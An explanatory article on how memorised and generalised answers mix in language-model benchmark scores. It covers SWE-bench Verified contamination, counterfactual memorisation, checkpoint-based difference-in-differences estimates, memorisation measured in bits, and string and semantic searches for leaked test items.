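# Separating memorisation from generalisation in language model performance using attribution methods

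## Why a benchmark score mixes memorised and generalised answers

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that AI developers had used since August 2024 to show how well their models write software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had trained on some of the solutions, and many of the tests that mark the answers were faulty.

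A benchmark is a set of questions with a fixed rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share of questions it gets right. A model can answer correctly through memorisation, because it trained on that question or on text that gives its answer. It can also answer correctly through generalisation, because it learned something across many examples that applies to questions it hasn't seen. Most scores include both kinds of correct answer, and the proportions can't be worked out from the score alone.

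### How test questions get into a model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, billions of them in a large model. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions fit a large body of text, the training corpus. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ it is

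$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A token the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 0.99 adds about 0.01. The formula uses only these probabilities, however the model arrived at them. A model that has stored a solved arithmetic problem word for word will predict the digits of the answer well, and so will a model that can do the arithmetic.

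*SoK* (Hartmann, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of memorisation in large models, describes three stages of training. Pretraining uses documents, mostly public ones such as web pages and books. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good responses. In the last stage, people rate the model's answers, and those ratings train a second model that steers the first. A benchmark question can enter the training data at any stage, most obviously when someone has posted it on a web page. Exposure means that the question appears in the training corpus, whether as the original, a copy or a reworded version. Contamination is exposure that can distort a benchmark's scores.

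### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was vulnerable to memorisation from the start because its tasks come from the kind of public code that many AI developers train on. Each task is built from a bug report in one of 12 public Python projects and the fix that a programmer wrote at the time. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code and writes its own fix. It passes if the repaired code passes a set of hidden tests.

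To look for leaked solutions, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task, the human fix and the tests, and 15 turns to elicit details it had not supplied. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the human fix or exact wording from the problem statement. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash returned details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

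Those replies are very strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the tasks. They don't show how many passes depended on that training, since a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out. GPT-5.2 provides a more telling case. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including one whose hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not ask for. In its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its final answer), GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter and placed it around version 4.1 of Django, the software under repair. It may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from a copy of the benchmark, but that is similar to exposure to the benchmark because the answer still depends on text that supplied it.

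The faulty tests are a separate problem, and they mostly push scores down. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers to a task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests insisted on details that the description never gave, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8% the tests checked for extra features that the description left out. Miscellaneous faults made up the remaining 5.1%. Now, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, about 16% of the whole benchmark, so even an excellent programmer with no memory of the fixes would struggle to pass much more than 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. (The engineers looked only at tasks that gave o3 trouble, so nobody should apply the 59.4% to the other 362.)

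When a test requires a function name that the task doesn't disclose, a model that trained on the fix can supply the name and pass, while a model that writes an equally good fix from scratch fails. Passing such a task is therefore some evidence that the model saw the fix in training.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same probing had found fewer and milder leaks. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the tests accepted incomplete fixes, so bad marking can also raise a score without any memorisation.

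### From recitation to method

Word-for-word reproduction is the clearest case of memorisation, but even it takes several forms. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) distinguishes the recitation of text that recurs often in the corpus, the reconstruction of text with a predictable pattern, and the recollection of rare text. The number of memorised sequences grew with model size and training time in all three categories.

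Recalling a fact is a looser form of memorisation than repeating text word for word, because a model can state a fact in words it never read. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and the answer is "appeal to ignorance". Nobody can derive that name from the question, so knowing it depends on having come across it before.

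A model may also answer a new problem by applying a familiar template. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model trained on three school maths problems and another trained on ten thousand. The first may have to work out the next problem, while the second may rely on something like muscle memory, even though neither has seen that exact problem before. *MatheMagic* (2025) shows how such a habit can lead to errors. Its problems change the rules of arithmetic and include examples of the new rules, so ordinary arithmetic usually gives a wrong answer. Qwen2.5 32B, the larger of the models it discusses by name, partly adapted as it saw more examples, but still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would predict.

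At the generalisation end of the range, a model applies a method to a problem unlike those it trained on, choosing the steps itself. It is unclear where following a template ends and applying a method begins. Hartmann and colleagues state that there is no clear boundary between memorisation and generalisation, though formal definitions can draw a workable one by comparing models trained with and without a given text. They also point out that a correct answer to a factual question isn't enough to tell how the model arrived at it. If the corpus states that A is a student of B, and elsewhere that B is a professor at university X, a model that correctly answers that A studies at X may have inferred it from those two facts, seen it stated in another document, or guessed.

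Whether recall is a fault depends on the claim the score is used to support. A test of factual knowledge is supposed to measure what a model has stored, and Hartmann and colleagues consider memorising facts necessary for answering questions at all. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability in question. For GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, that ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and repeating a stored answer is no evidence of it.

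Even a benchmark of factual knowledge is less reliable if its questions leak into the training data. The questions are a small sample of those that could be asked, and a model trained on them will seem to know more about the rest than it does.

### How much of a score does exposure explain?

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 equally hard items, 20 of them exposed. A model gets 90% of the exposed items right and 60% of the clean ones.

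| | Items | Correct | Correct had nothing leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Clean | 80 | 48 | 48 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 60 |

The model scores 66%. It would have scored 60% without exposure, so the score inflation, which is the difference between the two, is 6 points. This equals the exposed share multiplied by the gap in accuracy, $0.20\times(0.90-0.60)=0.06$.

The model answered 18 exposed items correctly. Its accuracy on clean items suggests it would have got 12 of them right without exposure, so exposure accounts for the other 6. Counting all 18 as memorised would overstate the effect of exposure threefold. These accuracy figures are not enough to identify which 6 answers depended on exposure.

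This estimate of inflation assumes that the leaked and clean items are equally hard. Well-known questions get copied around the web more than obscure ones, and they may also be easier. If the model would have got 80% of the 20 leaked items right without exposure, inflation is only 2 points. The estimate could also be too low, because training on the leaked items may have taught the model the benchmark's style and so raised its accuracy on the clean ones. That gain is shallow generalisation if it reaches unseen items of this benchmark but not other tests of the same skill. If the true unexposed accuracy was 55% throughout, inflation is 11 points. The observed score is 66% in every case, so measuring inflation requires knowing how the model would have scored had it never trained on the items. This is why some researchers deliberately plant test items in training and compare the results with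 those of a model trained without them.

### Reworded and disguised tests

Changing the questions instead of the model takes fewer resources. If rewording a question keeps its meaning but lowers the score, the model was presumably relying on the original wording. *LastingBench* (2025) interprets its score drops on reworded questions this way. It also tests models on questions rewritten to contradict the originals. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer to 40% of these contradictory questions. This is better evidence of memorisation than a drop in score because the original answer is now wrong, but a model that missed the change in the question would also give that answer.

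*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful work of this type, and it shows how much a drop in score leaves unexplained. It uses 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, where school pupils work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. The team replaced the language's letters with others in up to six ways per problem, following hand-written rules that keep the problem solvable. In one Turkish problem, the ending of a word depends on which pair its last vowel belongs to, so the swap has to preserve those pairs. The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems and at most 0.48 on the altered ones.

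Memory of the published problems can't fully explain the fall, because the drop was about as large on five problems from the 2025 competition that the team tested before they appeared online. Splitting the text differently did not improve one multilingual model's scores, which is some evidence against the idea that odd letter sequences might break into unhelpful tokens. Unfamiliar spelling may simply be harder to work with. In a randomised trial with 172 people on six of the easier problems, people's performance fell by 5.7% on the disguised versions. The performance of reasoning models (those trained to work at length before answering) fell by 5.8% on the same problems.

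Khouja and colleagues attribute much of the gap to knowledge of the languages, and they have some evidence for this. With the explanatory material removed, GPT-4o could still translate "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh, and among the harder problems the drops were larger for languages with more speakers. But a model that can translate new sentences into Welsh has generalised, even though the puzzle is meant to test a different skill. So the gap between 0.59 and 0.48 is not an estimate of the memorised part of the score.

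Other ways of disguising questions can also lower scores for reasons besides lost recall. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models tracked the state of 35 games through several moves while the words in the rules changed. Performance fell only mildly. Replacing the original terms with ordinary dictionary words hurt most, and replacing them with random strings hurt least. Lost recall alone would not easily explain this difference. Words whose everyday meanings clash with the rules probably confuse the models. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports much bigger average drops, of 41% to 49%, on logic questions rewritten in equivalent forms, but one of its disguises turns numbers into planets (Venus for 2, Mars for 4), and decoding the planets is extra work. *SynthWorlds* argues that rewording and substitution cannot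 cleanly separate recall from reasoning. It instead builds two sets of documents with the same structure, one about the real world and one about an invented world where stored facts are useless.

### Does keeping the test private help?

If leaked questions drive scores up, benchmarks with secret questions should stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, checked this across 60 benchmarks and found no such advantage. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models bunch together so closely, near the highest scores seen so far, that it no longer separates them. With $s_1$ and $s_5$ the best and fifth-best scores on $n$ items, their index is

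$$S=\exp(-R^2),\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}.$$

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, defined as a value of 0.7 or more. Public and private benchmarks had similar saturation. The most consistent predictors were a benchmark's age and its number of test items. Older benchmarks and those with fewer test items were more saturated, though the trend with age alone was modest and not statistically significant.

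This makes it hard to blame saturation mainly on leaks, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a comparison of 4 with 56 would detect only a very large difference. The index is also sensitive to the formula's use of the square root of $n$, which the team chose so that huge benchmarks would not dominate. For 500 items and scores of 81% and 76%, the index is about 0.85, which is high. With the ordinary standard error, which uses $n$ itself, it would be about 0.02, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band.

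Saturation and inflation are different quantities. The index measures how far apart the leading models are, and five models could score close together either because they all memorised the answers or because they can all do the task. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't stop developers from tuning their models, year after year, to a known style of question. That tuning would produce shallow generalisation even if no questions leaked, which fits the finding that a benchmark's age matters more than its secrecy.

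### Tracing answers to their sources

Models now solve problems that had no published answer to memorise. One example is the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve a basic logic problem. Lance Fortnow reported that it is false in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. The useful question is therefore what a given score measures.

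Attribution methods try to distinguish memorised answers from generalised ones by looking for where each answer came from. Training data attribution estimates how much each document in the training corpus contributed to an answer. Other methods compare the question and answer with word patterns in the corpus, counting how often the same phrases occur there and how often they occur together. Component attribution switches off or alters part of the model, such as a layer or a group of weights, and measures how the answer changes.

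## Defining what counts as memorised

Before tracing an answer to its source, a tester needs to define which answers count as memorised. Researchers use several definitions, which can give different results for the same text. A paragraph with a thousand copies on the web may count as strongly memorised under one common definition and barely memorised under another.

### Continuing a text word for word

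Verbatim memorisation is the ability to continue a training text word for word when given its beginning. In the usual formal definition, a text is $(k,\ell)$-extractable if a model given $k$ tokens of it correctly produces the next $\ell$. Checking this takes little compute because it requires only one model and a copy of the text.

The definition misses recalled answers that come out in new words, such as the name of a fallacy in an exam question. Many benchmark answers are only a number or a letter, so there is no passage to recite. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) describes two looser versions, both of which still compare wording. One accepts a near match, using a score such as BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. The other estimates how often the text turns up over many random samples from the model.

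This definition also counts text that a model could have predicted anyway. Many Wikipedia articles open by saying that some place is an unincorporated community in some county of Virginia, and a model that has learned the pattern can continue such an article without having trained on it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) traces this error to the assumption that a model would have failed on the text without training on it. That assumption is reasonable for a long and peculiar passage, but not for a multiple-choice question with four options, where a model can score 25% by guessing.

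### Training with the text and without it

Counterfactual memorisation measures what the verbatim definition assumes. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed it for models that sort examples into classes, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted it to text. For a training text $x$ in a corpus $D$,

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\subset D,\;x\in S}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\subset D,\;x\notin S}\big[M(A(S),x)\big].$$

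Here $S$ is a random part of the corpus, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is any measure of how well that model does on $x$. The first term is the average performance of models trained with $x$, and the second is the average for models trained without it. For a benchmark question, $M$ can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Take an invented case. A tester trains 50 models on data that include a certain maths problem and 50 on data that don't. With the problem in training, 45 of the 50 models solve it. Without it, 30 do. The counterfactual memorisation is $0.90-0.60=0.30$, with a standard error of

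$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{50}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{50}}\approx0.08.$$

A 95% range therefore runs from about 0.14 to 0.46. The tester can be confident that exposure helped, but not about how much. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 825 models of each kind.

Both groups of models are tested on the same problem, so its difficulty can't explain a difference between their results. Comparing leaked items with clean ones doesn't control for difficulty in this way. A verbatim test on the first 50 models might also have flagged all 45 successes as suspicious, although about 30 of them would have happened anyway.

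Doing this separately for every text would be impractical. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimate that a dataset of 50,000 examples would need millions of training runs to get each standard error below 0.1. They instead train each model on a random part of the data. Each model then counts as "with" for the examples in its part and "without" for all the others, so the same models can be used for every example. The number of runs then depends on the precision the tester wants, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset.

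Zhang and colleagues used this method on news articles (RealNews), general web pages (C4) and English Wikipedia. For each dataset, they took about 2.1 million documents and trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of those documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. Their measure $M$ was the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct, given the preceding text.

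The most memorised documents were unusual, such as a press notice entirely in capitals (0.65) and a recipe laid out as a list (0.58). Reports of particular events scored lower, and one about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Documents could score low for two reasons. Two nearly identical posts about stock options scored about 0.04 because a model trained without one of them could still learn from many similar posts. The hardest documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

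Feldman shows that the average memorisation score over a training set equals the expected gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. On RealNews, the models got 47.6% of tokens right in training documents and 31.1% in new ones, so the average score was about 0.165. These numbers are high by the standards of ordinary pretraining. The models went through their data 60 times, and their accuracy on new documents began to fall after about five passes.

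### From a training text to a test item

A leaked question usually sits inside a longer document, such as a forum thread or a page of worked solutions. A tester therefore wants the effect of training on one text, $x$, on performance on another, $x'$:

$$\mathrm{infl}(x\Rightarrow x')=\mathbb{E}_{S:\,x\in S}\big[M(A(S),x')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S:\,x\notin S}\big[M(A(S),x')\big].$$

This is counterfactual influence, and counterfactual memorisation is the case where $x'$ and $x$ are the same text. The same 400 models are enough to estimate both.

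Zhang and colleagues measured the influence of their training documents on held-out documents. Most held-out documents received almost no influence from any single training document. The exceptions were mostly leaks. The strongest pair they show (0.38) was one news story that the crawler had collected twice, once from an "http" address and once from the "https" version. Two websites' copies of a report about Pope Benedict had an influence of 0.12, and two reworded accounts of an ice hockey match had 0.07. Below 0.02, they saw no relation between the documents.

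Influence fell as the wording diverged. Leaked benchmark questions are often reworded, but this may not make the leaks harmless. The models had only about 112 million weights, and the team suspected that models with a better grasp of language would show strong influence between texts that share content but no wording.

### Using the order of training

Training a frontier model 400 times is impractical. Lesci and colleagues also observe that averaging over many runs measures how much a type of model memorises under a certain training recipe, whereas the tester is asking about one score from one particular model.

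Their alternative needs only one training run, provided that someone saved copies of the model along the way (checkpoints) and recorded the order in which the data went in. It borrows a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Suppose a batch of texts enters training at a known step. The tester measures how well the model predicts those texts just before that step and again at a later checkpoint. The tester then does the same, at the same two checkpoints, for texts the model never trained on. With invented figures for the average log-probability per token (higher is better):

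| | Before the batch | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the batch | −2.50 | −2.38 | +0.12 |
| Texts never trained on | −2.54 | −2.47 | +0.07 |

The untrained texts improved by 0.07 because the model got better at language in general. Subtracting this from the 0.12 leaves 0.05 as the effect of training on the batch. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would have overstated the effect as 0.09, because the texts in the batch were already 0.04 easier before the model trained on them.

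In symbols, with $\bar Y_c(g)$ the average performance at checkpoint $c$ on texts that entered at step $g$, and $\infty$ for texts that never entered,

$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big).$$

The method assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens, which is hard to dispute. It also assumes that the model would have improved equally on both groups if it had trained on neither. This second assumption allows one group to be harder than the other. Further copies of a batch's texts later in the corpus would violate it, because the model would keep improving on that batch for a reason that doesn't apply to the untrained texts.

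Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of models whose weights and training corpus are both public. They used six sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained on the deduplicated version of the corpus. Larger models memorised more and kept it for longer, and the smallest had no lasting memorisation that the method could detect. The effect of a batch faded over the next 25,000 training steps or so and then levelled off. By the end of the first pass through the data, the latest batches had left the strongest traces, and many earlier ones had left none that was statistically significant. With only about 100 sampled texts for every thousand batches, though, the method could easily miss a small remaining effect. The pattern of memorisation in the 12-billion model correlated at 0.80 with that in the 410-million one, so a small model gives a fair idea of when a large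 one will memorise.

The estimate applies to groups of texts, so it can't show whether the model memorised a particular question. In principle, it could be applied to all the leaked questions in a benchmark, with unleaked questions from the same benchmark as the untrained group. Estimating score inflation mostly requires an average over the leaked questions, which this would provide.

### When other copies remain

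All of these comparisons assume that a model trained without a text has not seen near-copies of it either. Meeus and colleagues tested what happens when near-copies remain. They further trained GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, on pairs of questions and answers. One thousand pairs were unique. Another hundred came with five versions of the answer, the original and four in which one token had been swapped for a random one. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the resulting 1,500 records, and measured how much training on a record lowered the model's loss on it.

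The models memorised records with near-copies better than unique records. When the models received only the question, the BLEU score between their answers and the true ones was 0.36 for records with near-copies and 0.07 for unique records. The average effect alone would suggest that the models had memorised the records with near-copies much less, since it was 0.50 for those records and 1.41 for unique ones.

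The contradiction arises because a model trained without a given record still had an even chance of being trained on each of the record's four near-copies. Only 1 in 16 such models lacked all four, and the other 15 had trained on almost the same answer. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in real news text, where documents with more near-duplicates had lower counterfactual memorisation (a correlation of −0.39), whereas verbatim memorisation rises with the number of copies.

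Duplication matters a great deal for benchmarks because popular questions get copied. If a question and its solution appear on 40 websites, removing any one page from the training data will change almost nothing, so the counterfactual memorisation of each page will be close to zero even if the model would fail without all 40. The tester has to remove all the copies together, including semantic duplicates, which give the same content in different words.

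When nobody knows which texts are copies, the pattern of influence can hint at which ones are. Meeus and colleagues divided the largest influence on each record by the second largest. The ratio averaged 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for those with near-copies. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the image with the lowest ratio among those with above-average self-influence had a near-identical twin. The twin's influence on that image was 0.6681, and the image's influence on itself was 0.6680.

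### Memorisation in bits

Another family of definitions measures how much information about the training data a model has stored. These definitions use the link between probability and code length. An ideal code based on a model uses $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode an outcome to which the model assigns probability $p$, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three bits and one with probability 1/2 takes one.

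Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, divide a model's information into two parts. Unintended memorisation is information about the specific dataset. Generalisation is information about the process that produced the data. To find out how much a model can hold, they use data with nothing to generalise from. If the labels in a dataset are random, every improvement over guessing must come from memory. For $n$ examples with $V$ equally likely labels, the total is

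$$M_T=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\log_2 V+\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)\big),$$

in the form that Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, use for small models. With eight possible labels, a guesser needs three bits per label. A model that gives the right label probability 1/2 needs one, so it has memorised two.

Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. The largest model they trained, with 1.5 billion weights, could therefore hold about 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes. The text of a typical benchmark is far smaller, so a large model has room to memorise one. Capacity per weight varies, however. Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per weight in small models that learned labels for inputs of four tokens.

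The division into two parts is harder to apply to ordinary text, because nobody knows the true process that produces English prose or maths problems. Any estimate depends on the model used in place of that process. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, avoid this difficulty by inventing a language. It has 60 tokens in six categories of ten, A, B, C, D, E and U. Each sentence has one token from each of A to E, in that order, and a U token at the beginning or the end.

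A model that knows nothing gives every token probability 1/60, so a sentence costs $6\log_2 60=35.44$ bits. A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but has no idea which sentences were in its training data, has to choose between two positions for U and among ten tokens in each of six places. That costs

$$\log_2(2\times10^6)=20.93\text{ bits}.$$

Knowing the grammar can therefore reduce the average loss by at most 14.51 bits per sentence. If a model's average loss on training sentences falls below 20.93 bits, the model must have stored information specific to those sentences.

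The team trained models of three sizes on half of the possible A-to-E combinations and tested them on held-out combinations. At first, loss on training and held-out sentences fell together towards the baseline in all three models. The smallest model stayed near the baseline. In the medium and large models, loss on training sentences later dropped below the baseline, while loss on held-out sentences rose. By the end, the largest model gave nearly every training sentence a higher probability than a typical held-out one.

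The training data contained one million of the two million grammatical sentences, so a model that had memorised the training sentences perfectly would still need $\log_2 10^6=19.93$ bits for each. Memorisation can therefore lower the average by only one bit below the baseline. It can raise the number of bits needed for held-back sentences by much more, because the model takes probability away from them. An average above the baseline doesn't rule out memorisation. A model that has learned the grammar poorly but memorised some sentences could also have one, so the comparison with held-back sentences is needed as well.

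Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence against Morris and colleagues' finding that models memorise until their capacity fills and only then begin to generalise. The two findings conflict less than this suggests, because Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of increasing size, whereas Wang and colleagues followed single models through training. A model might well generalise first and still end up memorising a dataset small enough to fit within its capacity.

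Song and Ye provide a more direct test, since they varied the size of the model and followed its training. Their task was division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after reaching a prime. Some of their models had more than enough capacity to store every training answer, but still reached high accuracy on unseen divisions with no delay. Larger models memorised first and generalised later, a pattern known as grokking. Song and Ye explain the switch by proposing that a model does whichever it can do faster. Their fitted formula for random labels gives about 3,100 passes to memorise data that fill half of a model's capacity, and about 37 for data that fill a tenth. Spare capacity therefore speeds up memorisation, but doesn't make it inevitable when there is a rule to find.

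### Why rare cases need memorising

Feldman argues that a learner that does not memorise will do worse on new examples too. If so, memorisation is not just something to subtract from a score, as the discussion so far has suggested.

Most data contain a few common kinds of thing and many rare ones. Photographs of birds, for instance, cover many species from many angles, and some combinations appear only once in a training set. Suppose a learner can't get a kind right until it has trained on at least one example of it. If a kind that appears once among $n$ training examples has a true frequency of around $1/n$, it will probably come up again, and remembering it helps. But it may instead be an outlier that will hardly ever recur. The learner can't tell which from one example, so it does best by memorising both.

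Feldman puts a price on refusing. Let $\tau_1$ be the expected frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once in training. If $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind,

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

The learner's expected error on new examples is then at least the best achievable error plus $\tau_1$ for every once-seen example it gets wrong. For 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on), $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. About 17% of the training examples are of kinds that appear only once, so getting them all wrong would add roughly 8 percentage points to the error. With ten equally common classes, guessing would get a tenth of them right, which reduces the added error to Feldman's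 figure of about 7 points.

Feldman and Zhang tested this on image classifiers, training 2,000 models on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and 4,000 on the smaller CIFAR-100. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but the random removal would also have taken out about a third of the memorised images.

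In CIFAR-100, there were 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image strongly influenced a particular test image. Retraining without the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss fell on the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. Most of those test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. Some of this is leakage, since the pairs with influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and their images usually looked alike without being copies.

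The argument applies to language models only where a learner needs at least one example to get the answer right. This condition fits facts such as the capital of a small country, which nobody can work out. It fits arithmetic poorly, because a learner with the right method can solve a sum unlike any in its training data. Memorising should therefore help far more on a test of obscure facts than on GSM8K's school maths problems. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied the theory to language tasks, using influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model.

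Where the argument holds, a score doesn't divide neatly into memorised and generalised parts. For example, a model may classify a CIFAR-100 test image correctly only because it memorised one similar training image. This is generalisation in the sense that the test image is new to the model, but it also depends on memorisation, because the model would get the test image wrong if it were trained without that one image.

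Answers that combine several memorised facts are even harder to account for. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model deal with new combinations of them. In the earlier example, a model infers where A studies from one document naming A's teacher and another naming the teacher's university. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time when trained on both documents, and removing either one lowers its accuracy to 10%. Each document then has an influence of 0.8, and the two add up to 1.6, more than the whole score. If the training data instead contains two copies of a page that states the answer outright, the sum is too low. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so the influences add up to zero, even though removing both would lower accuracy to 10%.

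Score inflation doesn't have this problem because it is a single number for all the exposed items and their copies, so nobody has to divide it among documents. But on a benchmark full of rare facts, much of the score left after subtracting the inflation may still come from memory.

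## Finding exposed test items and measuring what exposure adds to a score

To measure score inflation, testers first find which test items were in the training corpus. They have to find every copy of an item, including reworded ones. They also need access to the corpus, so most of this work uses open-data models, whose developers publish the training text along with the weights. Testers usually search for matching strings first, because that takes little compute, and then for texts with a similar meaning. A person or a language model then decides which candidates are true matches.

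### Matching strings

The usual string search compares n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. OpenAI's check for GPT-3 used 13-grams. For GPT-4, as *SCAN* (2025) describes, OpenAI took three random 50-character stretches from each test item and flagged the item if any appeared in the training data.

Changing one word can be enough to defeat a check for matching 50-character stretches. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, includes the question "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." The question is 58 characters long, so every 50-character stretch of it contains the word "given". The check would miss a web page that used "supplied" instead, even if the answer were printed underneath.

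String searches also produce false positives. A reading test that quotes Wikipedia will match every copy of the quoted passage, even where the question is absent. A page can also contain a question but not its answer, which should help a model less. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) separated these cases. It found matches for 29.1% of MMLU and 45.8% of C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Most of the matches across its six benchmarks included the answer.

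Exact copies of test items can get into training data even when developers filter for them. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, in the training data of the open-data model Olmo 3. The copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last training stage, during which Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. The researchers think the copies were the likely reason. They may well be right, but the stage also included other problems, so only a run without the copies could confirm it. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error.

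### Searching by meaning

A semantic duplicate may share no long strings with the test item, so finding one requires a measure of similarity in content. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, and texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

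which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes altogether. They compared this data with MBPP, ZebraLogic, CodeForces (competitive programming problems) and MuSR (long murder mysteries in which the model must identify the killer). For each MBPP and CodeForces item, they took the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets and sent either the closest 100 or a random 100 to a judge.

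Similarity alone does not reliably identify duplicates. At the lower end of that top 0.1%, almost none of the candidates were duplicates, and even above a cosine similarity of 0.8, only 60–85% were. Most of the close matches for ZebraLogic were puzzles of the same type but far simpler than the test items. For MuSR, the highest similarity was around 0.4, and the team found nothing resembling a MuSR problem when they read the candidates.

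### Judging the matches

Gemini 3 Flash judged the pairs first, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked those it flagged. A training text counted as a duplicate if it set the same task as the test item or a more general one, or if it supplied the insight needed to solve that item. This definition is broad. For the question about flattening a list, for example, the search found a function that does the same job with a different algorithm.

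By this standard, every MBPP item and 75.9% of CodeForces items had at least one duplicate in the data. The kinds of filters developers use would have caught very few of these duplicates. GPT-4's 50-character check removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the tested filters combined removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

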